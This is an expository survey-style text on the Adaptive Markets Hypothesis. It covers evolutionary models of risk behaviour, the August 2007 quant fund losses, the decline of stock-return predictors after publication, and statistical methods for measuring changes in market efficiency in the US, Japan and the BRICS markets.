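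The same reasoning yields risk aversion. Suppose that a safe choice always gives three offspring, and a risky one gives two or some larger number with equal probability. Selection favours dividing choices equally between the two only if the larger number is 4.5, because 2 × 4.5 = 3 × 3. The risky choice then gives 3.25 offspring on average, 0.25 more than the safe one. If its bad outcome is one offspring instead of two, the good outcome has to be nine, and the average is then five, two more than the safe choice gives.

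Brennan and Lo also try to explain loss aversion, which they describe as taking fewer risks with gains than with losses. For years, business students at MIT had answered two hypothetical questions. Most preferred a certain $240,000 to a 25% chance of $1 million, and nearly all preferred a 75% chance of losing $1 million to a certain loss of $750,000. Together, these choices would leave them $10,000 worse off than the two options they rejected.

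The explanation is that the number of children a person can raise has a floor and a ceiling. Someone who would be too poor to raise any children after a loss has little to lose by gambling to avoid it, while someone already rich enough to raise as many as possible gains little from more money. This account fits the students' answers, but it relies on a link between money and children that nobody measured for these students. The students did not show the pattern with smaller amounts, which Brennan and Lo consider telling because small sums hardly affect a person's total wealth.

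### Do people match for this reason?

Evidence that people match probabilities doesn't show that selection under shared risk is the cause. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) proposed a rival explanation in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*. They bred simulated animals that had to predict the next item in a repeating sequence, then gave them a sequence without a pattern. The animals with little neural capacity kept choosing the more common item, which is the best policy. Those with more capacity, which had evolved to find patterns, matched probabilities and did worse.

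The two accounts differ on which species match. Brennan and Lo cite reports of matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates as a sign that the behavior has an ancient origin. Feher da Silva and Baldo point out that many species stick with the better option while humans tend to match, which suggests that matching is a by-product of human intelligence.

*To maximize or randomize?* reports an experiment with real money that gives some support to each side. Players guessed the outcome of a lottery with two possible results. Many matched probabilities, and how much they randomised depended on the payoffs, as the evolutionary models predict. But players who thought they had found a pattern also randomised more, as one would expect if matching comes from looking for patterns. Both explanations are consistent with Lo's broader claim that a bias may be a useful habit in the wrong environment,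 but they differ on which environment made the habit useful.

Brennan and Lo's second paper adds intelligence, which they define as any correlation between a creature's choices and its reproductive success. In the nest example, a creature that could forecast the weather perfectly would have three offspring every season. If the brain needed for this reduced the number to two, its family would still grow faster than the best family of unthinking creatures, which multiplies by 1.71 each season, but at 1.5 it would lose out to creatures that choose at random. Selection therefore sets a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile without any creature calculating it, which is a formal version of Lo's answer to Simon's critics.

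### When the climate changes

If the probability of sun falls from 75% to 25%, the family that used to grow fastest shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, as the last column of the table shows. It still builds the same share of its nests in the valley, which is too many now that sun is less likely.

Lo and Zhao (2026) prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that the growth a family loses through unsuitable behaviour equals the Kullback–Leibler distance (also used for the betting market) between the probabilities in its environment and those in its behaviour. In this example, the loss is 0.549 per generation, so the best-adapted family now outgrows the previously favoured family by a factor of about 1.73 per generation.

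As in the betting market, recovery is slower when the type suited to the new conditions has become rare. If that type makes up 1% of the population when the climate changes, and all the rest belong to the previously favoured type, it will typically become the majority after about 8 generations, compared with about 25 if it makes up one in a million. Lo and Zhao show that selection alone can be arbitrarily slow for this reason. If none are left, their behaviour can't return without mutation. To someone who watched only the totals, a quick recovery would look as if the creatures had learned about the new climate, though none had.

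A family that chooses each site half the time avoids the problem, because it grows by a factor of 1.5 in either climate. If the two climates alternate and last equally long, it does better overall than the 75% family, which averages only about 1.30. But it falls behind while sun is common, and after 100 generations of mostly sunny weather, the 75% family would typically outnumber it by nearly 500,000 to one. Fund managers who follow Lo's advice to use several strategies face the same difficulty, because clients may leave them for specialists with better returns during a long stable period.

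### From nests to portfolios

The model's mathematics is easy to apply to investors. Let *f* be the fraction of an investor's wealth in one of two assets, and let wealth take the place of offspring. The investor doesn't have to randomise, because he can divide his money between the assets. An investor who follows the Kelly rule corresponds to the family that matches probabilities.

But few investors try to maximise growth. Brennan and Lo cite Samuelson's objection that only a person with logarithmic utility should do so, and they concede that the argument for maximising growth is much more compelling for populations than for portfolios. A cautious saver who ends up poorer than a Kelly investor may have got what he wanted. Brennan and Lo also assume that the odds stay the same from one generation to the next and that extreme outcomes are not too common, which they consider less plausible for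 financial data than for biology.

Fund managers often have another aim, which is to outperform their rivals. Lo, H. Allen Orr and Ruixun Zhang studied investors with this aim in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (2018). They found that the Kelly rule is best for these investors only under certain conditions, and that the right choice depends on an investor's existing wealth relative to the others'.

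The numbers from the nest example show why. Suppose that one asset has a 75% chance of tripling in value and otherwise becomes worthless, while a second asset triples only when the first becomes worthless, and is otherwise worthless itself. A large rival divides its money equally between them. A tiny fund that wants the highest expected share of total wealth next year should put everything into the likelier asset, even though this carries a 25% chance of ruin. A fund that already owns nearly all the wealth should put only about 63% into that asset, which is closer to its rival's equal split. The Kelly rule would put 75% into it. If the tiny fund repeats its choice every year, it will eventually be ruined, but its manager may have left by then.

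Lo and Zhang's 2024 book, *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, brings together these models and the wider theory. The models give the idea of maladaptive behaviour a firmer basis by showing which behaviour selection will favour in a specified environment and how much harm that behaviour does when the environment changes. They are less useful for explaining market efficiency, because human traders learn, imitate one another and raise money from clients, so a successful strategy can spread much faster than by inheritance. Lo and Zhao find that creatures that pass on what they have learned adapt faster than selection alone allows, as long as they learn effectively, and do not have to wait for a rare type to multiply.

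The binary choice model also has no prices, and therefore no crowding. When it is sunny, a valley nest produces three offspring regardless of how many other nests are there, so a family's growth never reduces the number of offspring each member has. Farmer's model includes crowding but leaves out the psychology. A model would need both to derive the rise and fall of efficiency that Lo described in 2004.

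## 2007–2026: what happens to a strategy's profits when others copy it

In Farmer's model, a second speculator who learns a company's timetable reduces the first one's profit. Real funds keep their positions secret, so researchers can rarely count how many follow the same strategy. But they can simulate a well-known strategy on past prices to see whether it earned less as money flowed into funds that trade similarly, and they can compare the returns on a pattern before and after its publication.

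### Buying yesterday's losers

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a contrarian strategy, which buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners short. Its position in share *i* is

*w*ᵢ = −(1/*N*)(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ),

where *N* is the number of shares, *R*ᵢ is the share's return yesterday and *R*ₘ is the average return of all the shares yesterday.

Suppose that yesterday one share rose by 3%, a second rose by 1% and a third fell by 1%. Their average return is 1%, so the strategy shorts the first share, holds none of the second and buys an equal amount of the third. With $100 million on each side, it makes $600,000 if the first share rises by 0.2% today and the third by 0.8%. American rules required most investors to put up at least $100 million for such a position, so the return on that minimum is 0.6%.

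The strategy makes money when prices move too far and then come back. For example, a seller in a hurry may push a share's price down, and the contrarian profits by buying the share and waiting for the price to recover. But if the seller has more to sell the next day, the price falls again and the contrarian loses.

Khandani and Lo applied the strategy to American shares from January 1995 to August 2007. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios, calculated without subtracting the risk-free rate. Leverage is the total of long and short positions divided by capital, so it is 2 in the example above.

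| Year | Average daily return | Sharpe ratio | Leverage needed to match the 1998 return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | 53.9 | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 0.31% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| 2003 | 0.21% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 2.8 | 9.0 |

Nobody could have earned 1.38% a day in 1995, because the simulation ignores the cost of trading nearly 4,800 stocks every day. Some of that return was probably an illusion, since a price that moves back and forth between dealers' buying and selling prices looks as if it is reversing. Khandani and Lo used the strategy as a measuring tool and weren't recommending it as an investment.

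Competition is one explanation for the decline. By the start of 2007, hedge funds in their database that bought some shares and shorted others managed a record total of more than $160 billion. But share prices had also become less volatile, trading technology had improved, and since 2001 American exchanges had quoted prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar. Each of these three changes could have reduced the strategy's return even if nobody had copied it.

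Money kept flowing into such funds even though their strategies were earning less. Khandani and Lo attribute this to the funds borrowing more to keep up the returns their investors expected.

### Four days in August

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares by computer model lost heavily. Press reports put their losses for the month so far at between 5% and 30%. The simulated strategy lost money on the same days. The last two columns show the strategy with a leverage of 8, about what it would have needed in 2006 to match its 1998 return. The last column assumes the fund starts with $100 million and adjusts its positions every evening to keep its leverage at 8.

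| Day | Basic return | Return with a leverage of 8 | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.4 million |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.6 million |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.9 million |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.6 million |

Over the whole week, the basic strategy lost only 0.43%, an ordinary loss. But a fund with leverage of 8 had lost a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening. If it then halved its positions for safety, or because its lenders insisted, Friday's recovery brought it back to only about $84 million.

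Khandani and Lo argue that one or more large funds quickly sold off a portfolio, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. As the funds sold the shares they owned and bought back the ones they had shorted, they pushed prices against everyone with similar positions. Other funds lost money and cut their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same direction. By Friday most of the selling was over, and prices moved back.

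In this account, crowding lowered the funds' average return and, by encouraging them to borrow, made each fund more vulnerable to the others' sales. Long-Term Capital Management had suffered from a similar combination in 1998. However, the contrarian strategy on shares showed no sign of distress that year, and Khandani and Lo took this as evidence that different kinds of fund had since become more closely connected.

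Khandani and Lo measured the returns of a simulated portfolio and the size of the funds that chose to report to a database, which left out many of the managers in the headlines. They inferred everything else, including the forced sale, the similar positions and the borrowing. They had no records of what funds borrowed, so they estimated the leverage of 8 from what a fund would have needed to keep up its returns.

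The indirect evidence is still fairly good. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose on the Tuesday and the Wednesday, so a general fall in the market cannot explain the losses on those days. Several portfolios of middle-sized companies were among the hardest hit. Khandani and Lo thought these companies would attract such funds most, since the largest companies offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade. Bad news about the companies would probably have lowered prices for longer than three days. But the evidence doesn't show who sold first, or whether they had to. Khandani and Lo acknowledged that several managers may have chosen to reduce their risk without realising how many others held the same shares.

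Their sequel, also titled *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), uses records of individual trades and simulated portfolios based on five measures of company value. It places the start of the trouble in July and identifies two bursts of selling, one on the morning of 1 August and one from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. These dates are more precise, but Khandani and Lo still had to infer the selling from prices.

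### Before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied strategies over several decades rather than in a single episode like August 2007. The strategies were based on 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. A predictor is a characteristic, such as a company's recent share return or its profits relative to its share price, that had helped to predict which shares would do better than others. For most predictors, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and shorted the fifth with the lowest.

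These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month in the years that the original researchers studied. Compared with that average, returns were 26% lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

The gap between the end of the data and the publication date, nearly five years on average, helps to separate the effect of luck from the effect of trading. Researchers who test many predictors and publish the best will include some that were only lucky, as Farmer had warned traders who test many strategies. Luck in the original data should not continue into new data, so the return should fall as soon as the original sample ends. Some traders also hear about research before publication, from conferences and working papers, and their trades reduce the return too. The 26% fall during the gap therefore includes both effects, so luck accounts for at most 26 percentage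 points of the total decline.

The other 32 points of the decline appeared only after publication, when the effect of luck should already have disappeared. McLean and Pontiff attribute them to investors who learned about the predictor and traded on it. If luck is the only other cause, 32 points is the minimum that this trading explains. For example, if luck accounted for 16 of the first 26 points, the trading would account for 42 of the total 58.

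Returns might have fallen even without publication, for example because trading became cheaper over the years. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average predictor in the same month. With this adjustment, the decline after publication was 53%, nearly as large as without it, but the decline before publication grew to 31%. The difference between the two therefore fell from 32 percentage points to about 22.

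In the first two years after publication, returns were about as low as they had been just before it, and most of the further decline came in the third and fourth years. The estimates for single years are imprecise, but a delay of a few years is roughly what Farmer and Geanakoplos would expect if traders wanted to see a strategy work before committing much money to it.

McLean and Pontiff also found more direct signs that traders had begun to use the predictors. In the original samples, short sellers had borrowed and sold slightly more of the shares that a predictor rated worst than of those it rated best. The difference was 0.14% of a company's shares, and it grew by 0.32 percentage points after publication. Trading volume in the predictor's shares rose by about 19%.

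A predictor's returns tended to move with those of other unpublished predictors until it was published, and then mostly with those of other published ones. The most likely reason is that the same investors were now trading all the published strategies together. If so, publication increases the kind of overlap that Khandani and Lo blamed for the losses of August 2007.

### Which predictors kept their returns

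Valuation predictors, which compare a company's share price with measures such as its sales or assets, declined least. Their average return fell from about 0.53% a month before publication to 0.40% afterwards. Predictors based only on prices and trading data fell from about 0.79% to 0.33%. McLean and Pontiff could not rule out that these differences were due to chance.

They expected predictors to keep more of their return if trading on them was expensive. Suppose two patterns each offer 1% a month. Exploiting the first costs 0.2%, because it involves large companies whose shares are easy to buy, sell and borrow. The second involves small companies and costs 0.7%. Traders who compete until nothing is left after costs will reduce the first pattern's return to 0.2%, but the second's only to 0.7%. Risk has a similar effect. A trader who is right about a mispriced share can still lose money if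 the company has bad luck, so he buys less of it.

The data fit part of this explanation. Predictors that relied on small or unusually volatile shares had higher returns than others after publication, but they had also had higher returns before it. For most measures of trading cost, McLean and Pontiff found no clear difference between costly and cheap predictors in how much returns fell. One possible reason is that informed traders had already exploited the patterns that were cheap to trade before anyone published them, which would make it harder to tell how much publication itself changed.

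### Luck, learning or cheaper trading

If publication causes the decline, unpublished patterns should last longer. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested this with about 29,000 computer-generated ratios of items from company accounts. They kept the ratios that would have predicted returns in the years covered by each published study. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the computer-generated ratios kept 51%.

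So most of the decline may have nothing to do with whether a journal publishes the particular predictor. But many of the computer's ratios resemble published ones, so publishing those could also remove the returns of the unpublished ones. For example, traders who read that companies with fast-growing inventories do badly will also move the prices of companies picked out by a slightly different measure of inventory growth.

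Luck is a poor explanation for the decline of the strongest patterns. Chen and colleagues picked the 20 types of ratio that best predicted returns between 1963 and 1980. If luck had produced those returns, they should have disappeared in 1981. On average they didn't fall until 2004, but from 2005 to 2022 they were about 40% as large as before 1981. Luck was also less likely to matter than in a typical study, because each type was an average of 65 ratios.

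For the weaker results in the literature, luck probably matters more. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that strategies' Sharpe ratios fall by an extra five percentage points for each year later they were published. Later researchers may have tried more candidates, or more capital may have been ready to exploit what they found. The other important variables point to luck. One is the number of steps needed to calculate the predictor, since a complicated formula gives a researcher more chances to fit accidents in the data.

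Predictable returns may also be a reward for risk, which the joint hypothesis problem makes hard to rule out. If a strategy earns more only because it is riskier, investors who learn about it should not rush to buy, and its return should persist. Chen and colleagues found that the original studies attributed 18% of the published predictors to risk. The returns on these predictors also declined, and if anything they did worse than the computer's ratios. Either the researchers had mistaken mispricing for risk, or the reward for those risks had fallen.

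Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, examined 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. This counts against luck as the source of the original returns, since an accident in American data shouldn't also appear abroad. It also shows that publication alone is not enough to remove a pattern, because investors everywhere can read the same journals. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading protect the patterns in other countries.

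A falling return therefore does not by itself prove that a strategy has become crowded. An earlier version of *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) fitted a curve to the declining Sharpe ratios of several strategies and treated departures from the curve as a sign of crowding. The revised paper drops that interpretation because the same curve could result from chance or from changes in risk, trading costs or the companies in the sample.

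### What was left after 2005

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published predictors separately for the years up to 2005 and the years after. To see how much of the return depended on very small companies, they repeated the calculation with only the largest ones, up to 3,000 companies that together make up 90% of the market's value. The table gives the median predictor's monthly return before trading costs.

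| Companies included | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Largest only | 0.26% | 0.07% |

The return fell by 60% among all companies and by 73% among the largest. That fits the idea that traders remove patterns more thoroughly where trading is cheap. However, comparing returns before and after 2005 cannot separate the effect of publication from that of faster computers and cheaper trading, which arrived around the same time.

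Among the largest companies after 2005, even the best strategies may have done well by luck. If 200 strategies were all worthless, their *t*-statistics (average returns divided by their standard errors) would still differ by chance, with a variance of about 1. Chen and Welch found a variance of 1.09, so only about 8% of it reflected real differences between strategies. The best strategy earned 0.66% a month, which shrinks to about 0.06% after Chen and Welch's adjustment for luck.

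Trading costs would have used up even that. Chen and Welch cite calculations by Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov that following a typical predictor means replacing about 40% of the portfolio every month. After 2005, the average return across all companies was slightly below zero once costs were deducted, and about 0.04% a month with the most careful trading. Chen and Welch accept that most of the original patterns were real but conclude that traders have exploited them until almost nothing is left for an investor in large companies.

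Valuation predictors had declined least in McLean and Pontiff's data up to 2013, but they were among those that earned almost nothing in large companies after 2005. Predictors based on profitability earned the most, about 0.25% a month before subtracting costs or adjusting for luck.

### Do strategies recover?

Lo expected the profit from a mistake in prices to return once enough competitors had left, although learning alone should remove it for good because traders won't forget the mistake. Khandani and Lo compared this to insurance against catastrophes. When too many insurers compete, premiums fall so low that a disaster bankrupts some of them. The survivors can then charge more, which attracts new insurers. Khandani and Lo expected hedge funds to go through the same cycle after August 2007.

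Khandani and Lo's contrarian strategy had already partly recovered twice. Its average return rose from 0.31% a day in 2001 to 0.45% in 2002, and from 0.21% in 2003 to 0.37% in 2004. Its Sharpe ratio more than tripled between 2001 and 2004, mostly because its returns became steadier. But the average return stayed far below its mid-1990s level, and Khandani and Lo didn't show that capital had left the strategy before either recovery.

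The 2011 sequel describes a pattern closer to the predicted cycle, but over days instead of years. A simulated strategy that made money by trading with people in a hurry was profitable before the week of 6 August, lost heavily that week, and was profitable again afterwards. Khandani and Lo concluded that traders who normally used this strategy had withdrawn their capital starting on 8 August. But they inferred the withdrawal partly from the strategy's losses, so the episode is weak evidence that withdrawing capital restores profits.

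Shi and Zhou (2017), in *Wax and wane of the cross-sectional momentum and contrarian effects*, looked for recoveries in profits in China. They ranked shares by past returns, bought the worst tenth and shorted the best tenth for a month, and repeated the test over successive five-year periods. When they ranked shares by a single month's return, the profits, adjusted for market risk, were statistically significant in the periods starting in 1996, 1997 and 1998, insignificant in the next two, and significant again in 2001–2005.

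Shi and Zhou see this as support for the AMH. But neighbouring periods share four of their five years, so the three early successes rest largely on the same data. Shi and Zhou also tested six versions of the strategy in every period, and with so many tests some results will gain or lose significance by chance. Some versions that ranked shares over longer spans became profitable only in later periods. That contradicts the idea that markets steadily become more efficient, but it doesn't show profits recovering, because those versions had not been clearly profitable before.

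Chen and Welch's results make a general recovery in returns since 2005 look unlikely, although a median over so many years might not show temporary recoveries. The results don't refute Lo's hypothesis, because the capital may not have left. If computers have made it permanently cheaper to exploit a pattern, traders can keep doing so while the return remains low, as Grossman and Stiglitz would also expect.

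Short selling measures that capital more directly. McLean and Pontiff cite a study by Samuel Hanson and Adi Sunderam that used short selling to estimate how much informed money was in two popular strategies. The strategies' returns were lower after short selling increased. The AMH also implies that returns should rise after short sellers leave.

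## 2004–2026: measuring whether market efficiency rises and falls

Lo's evidence that the efficiency of a whole market rises and falls was a single chart in his 2004 paper. Using monthly returns on the S&P index of American shares from January 1871 to April 2003, he plotted the correlation between one month's return and the next over a five-year window that moved forward a month at a time. In an efficient market with a constant required return, this correlation should stay near zero. Lo's curve rose and fell in long waves, which he interpreted as cycles in efficiency. By this measure, the market was more efficient in parts of the 1950s than in the early 1990s.

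### How the chart would look if nothing had changed

Even if the true autocorrelation had been zero in every month since 1871, an estimate from 60 monthly returns would have a standard error of about 1/√60, or 0.13, so about one estimate in twenty would fall outside ±0.25 by chance. The chart covers 132 years, enough for 26 separate five-year windows, and one or two of those should fall outside that range. A sliding window produces many more estimates, so the curve would very probably go above 0.3 or below −0.3 at some point.

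Sliding the window also makes noise look like cycles lasting several years, even if the market never changed. Two windows a month apart share 59 of their 60 returns, and two windows a year apart still share 48. A run of months that happens to look predictable therefore raises the curve when it enters the window and keeps it high until it leaves five years later.

### Average prices and false momentum

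Another problem with the data is that Lo used a series compiled by Robert Shiller, in which each index value is the average of that month's closing prices, according to *Dollar Cost Averaging Returns Estimation* (2021). This averaging makes prices seem to adjust more slowly than they do.

Suppose an index stands at 100 until the middle of March, when good news takes it to 110 at once, and it stays there. Month-end prices show a single rise of 10. But the monthly averages are 100 for February, about 105 for March and 110 for April, so they show two rises of about 5 in a row, as if traders had needed two months to absorb the news.

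The size of the effect is easiest to work out for a "month" of only two trading days. If *u*₂, *u*₃, *u*₄ and so on are the daily price changes, the average price changes by ½(*u*₂ + 2*u*₃ + *u*₄) from one month to the next, and then by ½(*u*₄ + 2*u*₅ + *u*₆). Both contain *u*₄. If the daily changes are independent with variance σ², the covariance is σ²/4 and the variance is 3σ²/2, so the correlation is 1/6. For a month of *m* days it is

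(*m*² − 1) / (4*m*² + 2).

With 21 trading days this comes to 0.249, and it never exceeds 0.25. The standard reference for this result is Working (1960), *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*. In *The Effect of Averaging Variables Which Are the Cumulative Sum*, Watkins advises using prices from a fixed point in each interval, such as its end, to avoid the problem.

In an efficient market, then, Lo's curve should hover around 0.25 instead of zero, and mostly stay between 0 and 0.5. Lo would count a period when the curve is close to zero as efficient, but it is more likely that month-end returns tended to reverse in that period. Averaging doesn't cause the curve's rises and falls, but it makes zero the wrong benchmark for perfect efficiency, so the comparison between the 1950s and the 1990s may be backwards.

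Economists knew about the problem before 2004. *Indexes of U.S. Stock Prices from 1802 to 1987* (Schwert, 1990) analysed how averaging and infrequent trading affected old American indexes, including the Cowles index, which supplies the S&P series before 1926.

Closing prices give a much lower figure. Kulikova and Kulikov (2023), in *Estimation of market efficiency process within time-varying autoregressive models*, found an autocorrelation of 0.083 in monthly S&P returns from late 1927 to June 2020, and 0.073 for the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies. With 1,112 months of data, the usual standard error is 0.03, so the S&P figure is statistically significant. But it means last month's return accounts for only 0.7% of the variance in this month's.

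### Better tests inside the window

Later researchers replaced the simple autocorrelation with tests that cover more than a one-month delay, such as the variance ratio. If returns are uncorrelated, their variances add, so the variance of yearly returns should be 12 times that of monthly returns. With a monthly standard deviation of 5%, the yearly one should be about 17.3%. If it is actually 20%, the variance ratio is 400/300, or 1.33, and price moves have tended to continue.

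The variance ratio can miss patterns that cancel out. An autocorrelation of 0.2 at one month and −0.4 at two months gives a three-month ratio of exactly 1. A portmanteau test avoids this by squaring the autocorrelations before adding them:

*Q* = *n*(*r*₁² + *r*₂² + … + *r*ₖ²),

where *n* is the number of returns and *r*ₖ is the estimated autocorrelation at a delay of *k* months. Squares can't cancel.

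In both tests, the researcher chooses how many delays to include, and someone who tries several numbers can report the most striking result. "Automatic" versions calculate that number from the data. A third kind, the generalised spectral test, also looks for patterns that no autocorrelation can pick up, such as a tendency for shares to rise after any large move, up or down.

The usual standard error, 1/√*n*, is too small when turbulent months cluster together, as they do in stock returns. Kulikova and Kulikov report that S&P returns have an excess kurtosis of 7.3, so extreme months are far more common than in a normal distribution. If the squared returns of neighbouring months also have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the usual one. The S&P's autocorrelation of 0.083 is then about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is no longer significant. Unless a test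 allows for this clustering, a turbulent decade can be mistaken for a change in efficiency.

In *Stock Return Predictability and the Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2011), Jae Kim, Abul Shamsuddin and Kian-Ping Lim applied automatic variance ratio, automatic portmanteau and generalised spectral tests to the Dow Jones index from 1900 to 2009. They found that returns were highly predictable during economic and political crises, and less predictable in bubbles than in normal times. They found no significant predictability during crashes, but their estimates for those periods were very uncertain.

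This is better evidence that predictability varies than Lo's chart is, because it uses several tests and relates the results to events that historians can date independently. But the tests use a moving window, and the researcher has to choose its width. A wider window makes the estimates less noisy but blurs any change.

### Letting the autocorrelation drift

Ito, Noda and Wada (2012), in *The Evolution of Stock Market Efficiency in the US*, dispensed with the window. In its simplest form, their model is

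*x*ₜ = α₀ + αₜ*x*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ, with αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ.

Here *x*ₜ is this month's return, *u*ₜ is the part that last month's return doesn't predict, and αₜ measures how strongly one month's return carries over into the next. Each month αₜ changes by a small random step *v*ₜ. The method estimates the path of αₜ by keeping both the forecast errors and the steps small. These aims have to be balanced, because αₜ can fit every return only by taking large steps, but may fit them badly if it stays constant.

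They turn αₜ into a "degree of market efficiency" by following a piece of news through the model. Suppose news raises the price by 10% this month and αₜ is 0.2. The price rises by a further 2% next month, 0.4% the month after, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. In an efficient market the total would be 10%. In the form used for a model with several months' delay, where *S* is the sum of the estimated coefficients, the measure is

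ζₜ = | *S* / (1 − *S*) |.

It is the difference between the eventual effect and the immediate effect, divided by the immediate effect. Despite its name, a higher value means a less efficient market.

| Coefficient | Eventual effect of news that first moves the price by 10% | ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| −0.2 | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 6.7% | 0.33 |

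The measure rates a market with momentum as less efficient than one with an equally strong reversal, although a trader could profit about as well from either. It can also miss a pattern. If the coefficients for one and two months' delay are 0.3 and −0.3, their sum is zero and so is ζ, yet past returns still help to predict the next one. Ito and colleagues note that a total effect of the right size is necessary for efficiency but not sufficient.

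Their confidence band tests whether a given month's value could be luck, which earlier drifting-coefficient models did not do. They draw returns at random from the data, which destroys any real autocorrelation, then fit the model to the shuffled series and record ζ for every month. They repeat this many times to find how large ζ gets by chance when returns have no autocorrelation. If the ζ estimated from the actual returns lies above the band, they call the market inefficient in that month. But shuffling also breaks up clusters of turbulent months, so the band may be too narrow when volatility is high.

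The assumed size of the steps still acts much like a window width, because a coefficient that can move quickly has to be estimated from fewer months. Kulikova and Kulikov estimated the variance of the steps from S&P returns at 0.0004. With steps of that size, a return 50 months away counts about a third as much towards the estimate as one from the same month, so the estimate is similar to one from a window several years wide with gradually declining weights. If a researcher uses ordinary least squares and gives squared forecast errors and squared steps equal weight, the amount of smoothing also depends on whether the returns are in fractions or percentages. Generalised least squares, which Ito and colleagues also allow, can weight the errors and steps using their estimated variances instead.

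### A century and a half of American shares

Ito and colleagues studied American returns from January 1871 to June 2012. They found the market efficient except in 1873–1879, 1902–1904, the New Deal years of the 1930s, and from 1957 to shortly after 1958. Efficiency fluctuated in cycles of 30 to 40 years, and the swings became smaller over time.

The regularity of the cycles is doubtful, because a sample of 141 years covers only about four of them and a smoothed estimate produces waves from noise, just as a moving window does. The series also starts in the same month as Lo's, which suggests that it contains the same monthly averages. If so, an efficient market would have a ζ of about 0.33, not zero. The long decline in the swings is harder to explain by averaging, which should affect every decade about equally.

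Ito, Noda and Wada extended the method to the G7 countries in a companion paper, *International Stock Market Efficiency* (2012). In the extended version, last month's return in one country can help predict this month's return in another. A market can pass every test on its own past returns and still react slowly to news from abroad. They report that both the links between the markets and their joint efficiency changed over time, along with events in the international financial system.

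Kulikova and Kulikov avoided the averaging problem by using closing prices, and they returned to a moving window, of 80 months. They concluded that the American market had almost always been efficient apart from two long spells, one connected with the Great Depression and the other with the 2008 financial crisis. They dated the second spell from October 2008 to May 2015, or from May 2009 to July 2014 in their summary of the results at the 5% level. In August 2009 the S&P's autocorrelation reached 0.46, well outside their 1% bounds of about ±0.29.

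A few terrible months in a row can explain the longer dating without the market having been inefficient for seven years. They would keep the estimate high for as long as they stayed in the 80-month window. The window that ends in May 2015 begins in October 2008, so October 2008 is in every window of that spell and in none outside it. The S&P fell by about 9% in September 2008, 17% in October and 7% in November, and those three months alone contribute roughly 0.2 to the value for August 2009.

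The recovery dates also differ between the two indexes. At the 5% level, the Dow became efficient again in September 2010 and the S&P in July 2014. The Dow's companies are among the largest in the S&P, and the same traders buy and sell them, so the gap of nearly four years is more likely due to imprecise dating than to a difference in efficiency.

Kulikova and Kulikov's second method, which lets the autocorrelation coefficient drift over time, gives weaker evidence that efficiency changes than their charts do. The estimated variance of the coefficient's steps is 0.00040 for the S&P (standard error 0.00039) and 0.00007 for the Dow (standard error 0.00016). A variance of zero would mean that the autocorrelation never changed, and these estimates don't clearly rule that out, even though the data include the Depression, a world war and the 2008 crisis.

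### Tokyo's two markets

Comparing two markets in the same country over the same period removes some of these difficulties, because a bias that affects both should largely cancel out. In *A Test of the Adaptive Market Hypothesis using a Time-Varying AR Model*, Noda (2012) used the method he developed with Ito and Wada to compare the first and second sections of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The first section had stricter listing requirements and far more trading. The current version of the paper covers October 1961 to December 2015.

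| | First section | Second section |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on last month's return, whole period | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average ζ | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation of ζ | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The first and second sections of the Tokyo Stock Exchange were both inefficient throughout the 1970s and 1980s, the years of the oil crises and Japan's asset price bubble. After the bubble burst in the early 1990s, the first section's efficiency improved and became steadier, but the second section's did not.

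A coefficient of 0.30 is surprisingly high for a large, busy market. It is more than three times the figure for American closing prices and close to what using monthly averages would produce by itself. Noda doesn't specify whether his index values are month-end prices or monthly averages. If they are averages, most of the first section's apparent inefficiency comes from the averaging.

The difference between the sections would remain, but some of it may come from the stale prices of small companies' shares. Investors can't profit from a stale price because they can't trade at it.

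Noda also tested the hypothesis that the coefficients were constant and firmly rejected it. However, his test statistic also covers the variance of the returns, so changing volatility alone could have caused the rejection.

He concluded that the results support the AMH only for the first section, because efficiency had improved there. But Lo's hypothesis doesn't predict steady improvement. It would fit equally well if the first section had become less efficient after the bubble, when many investors left, and if the second section's efficiency had stayed the same because its investors hadn't changed.

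### New and less developed markets

A new exchange should be a better place to look for adaptation, because it opens on a known date with inexperienced traders. Kulikova, Taylor and Kulikov (2024), in *Evolving efficiency of the BRICS markets*, examined monthly closing prices in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa from 1995 to 2020. The 2008 crisis and the pandemic affected all five markets, but all except China's were generally weak-form efficient.

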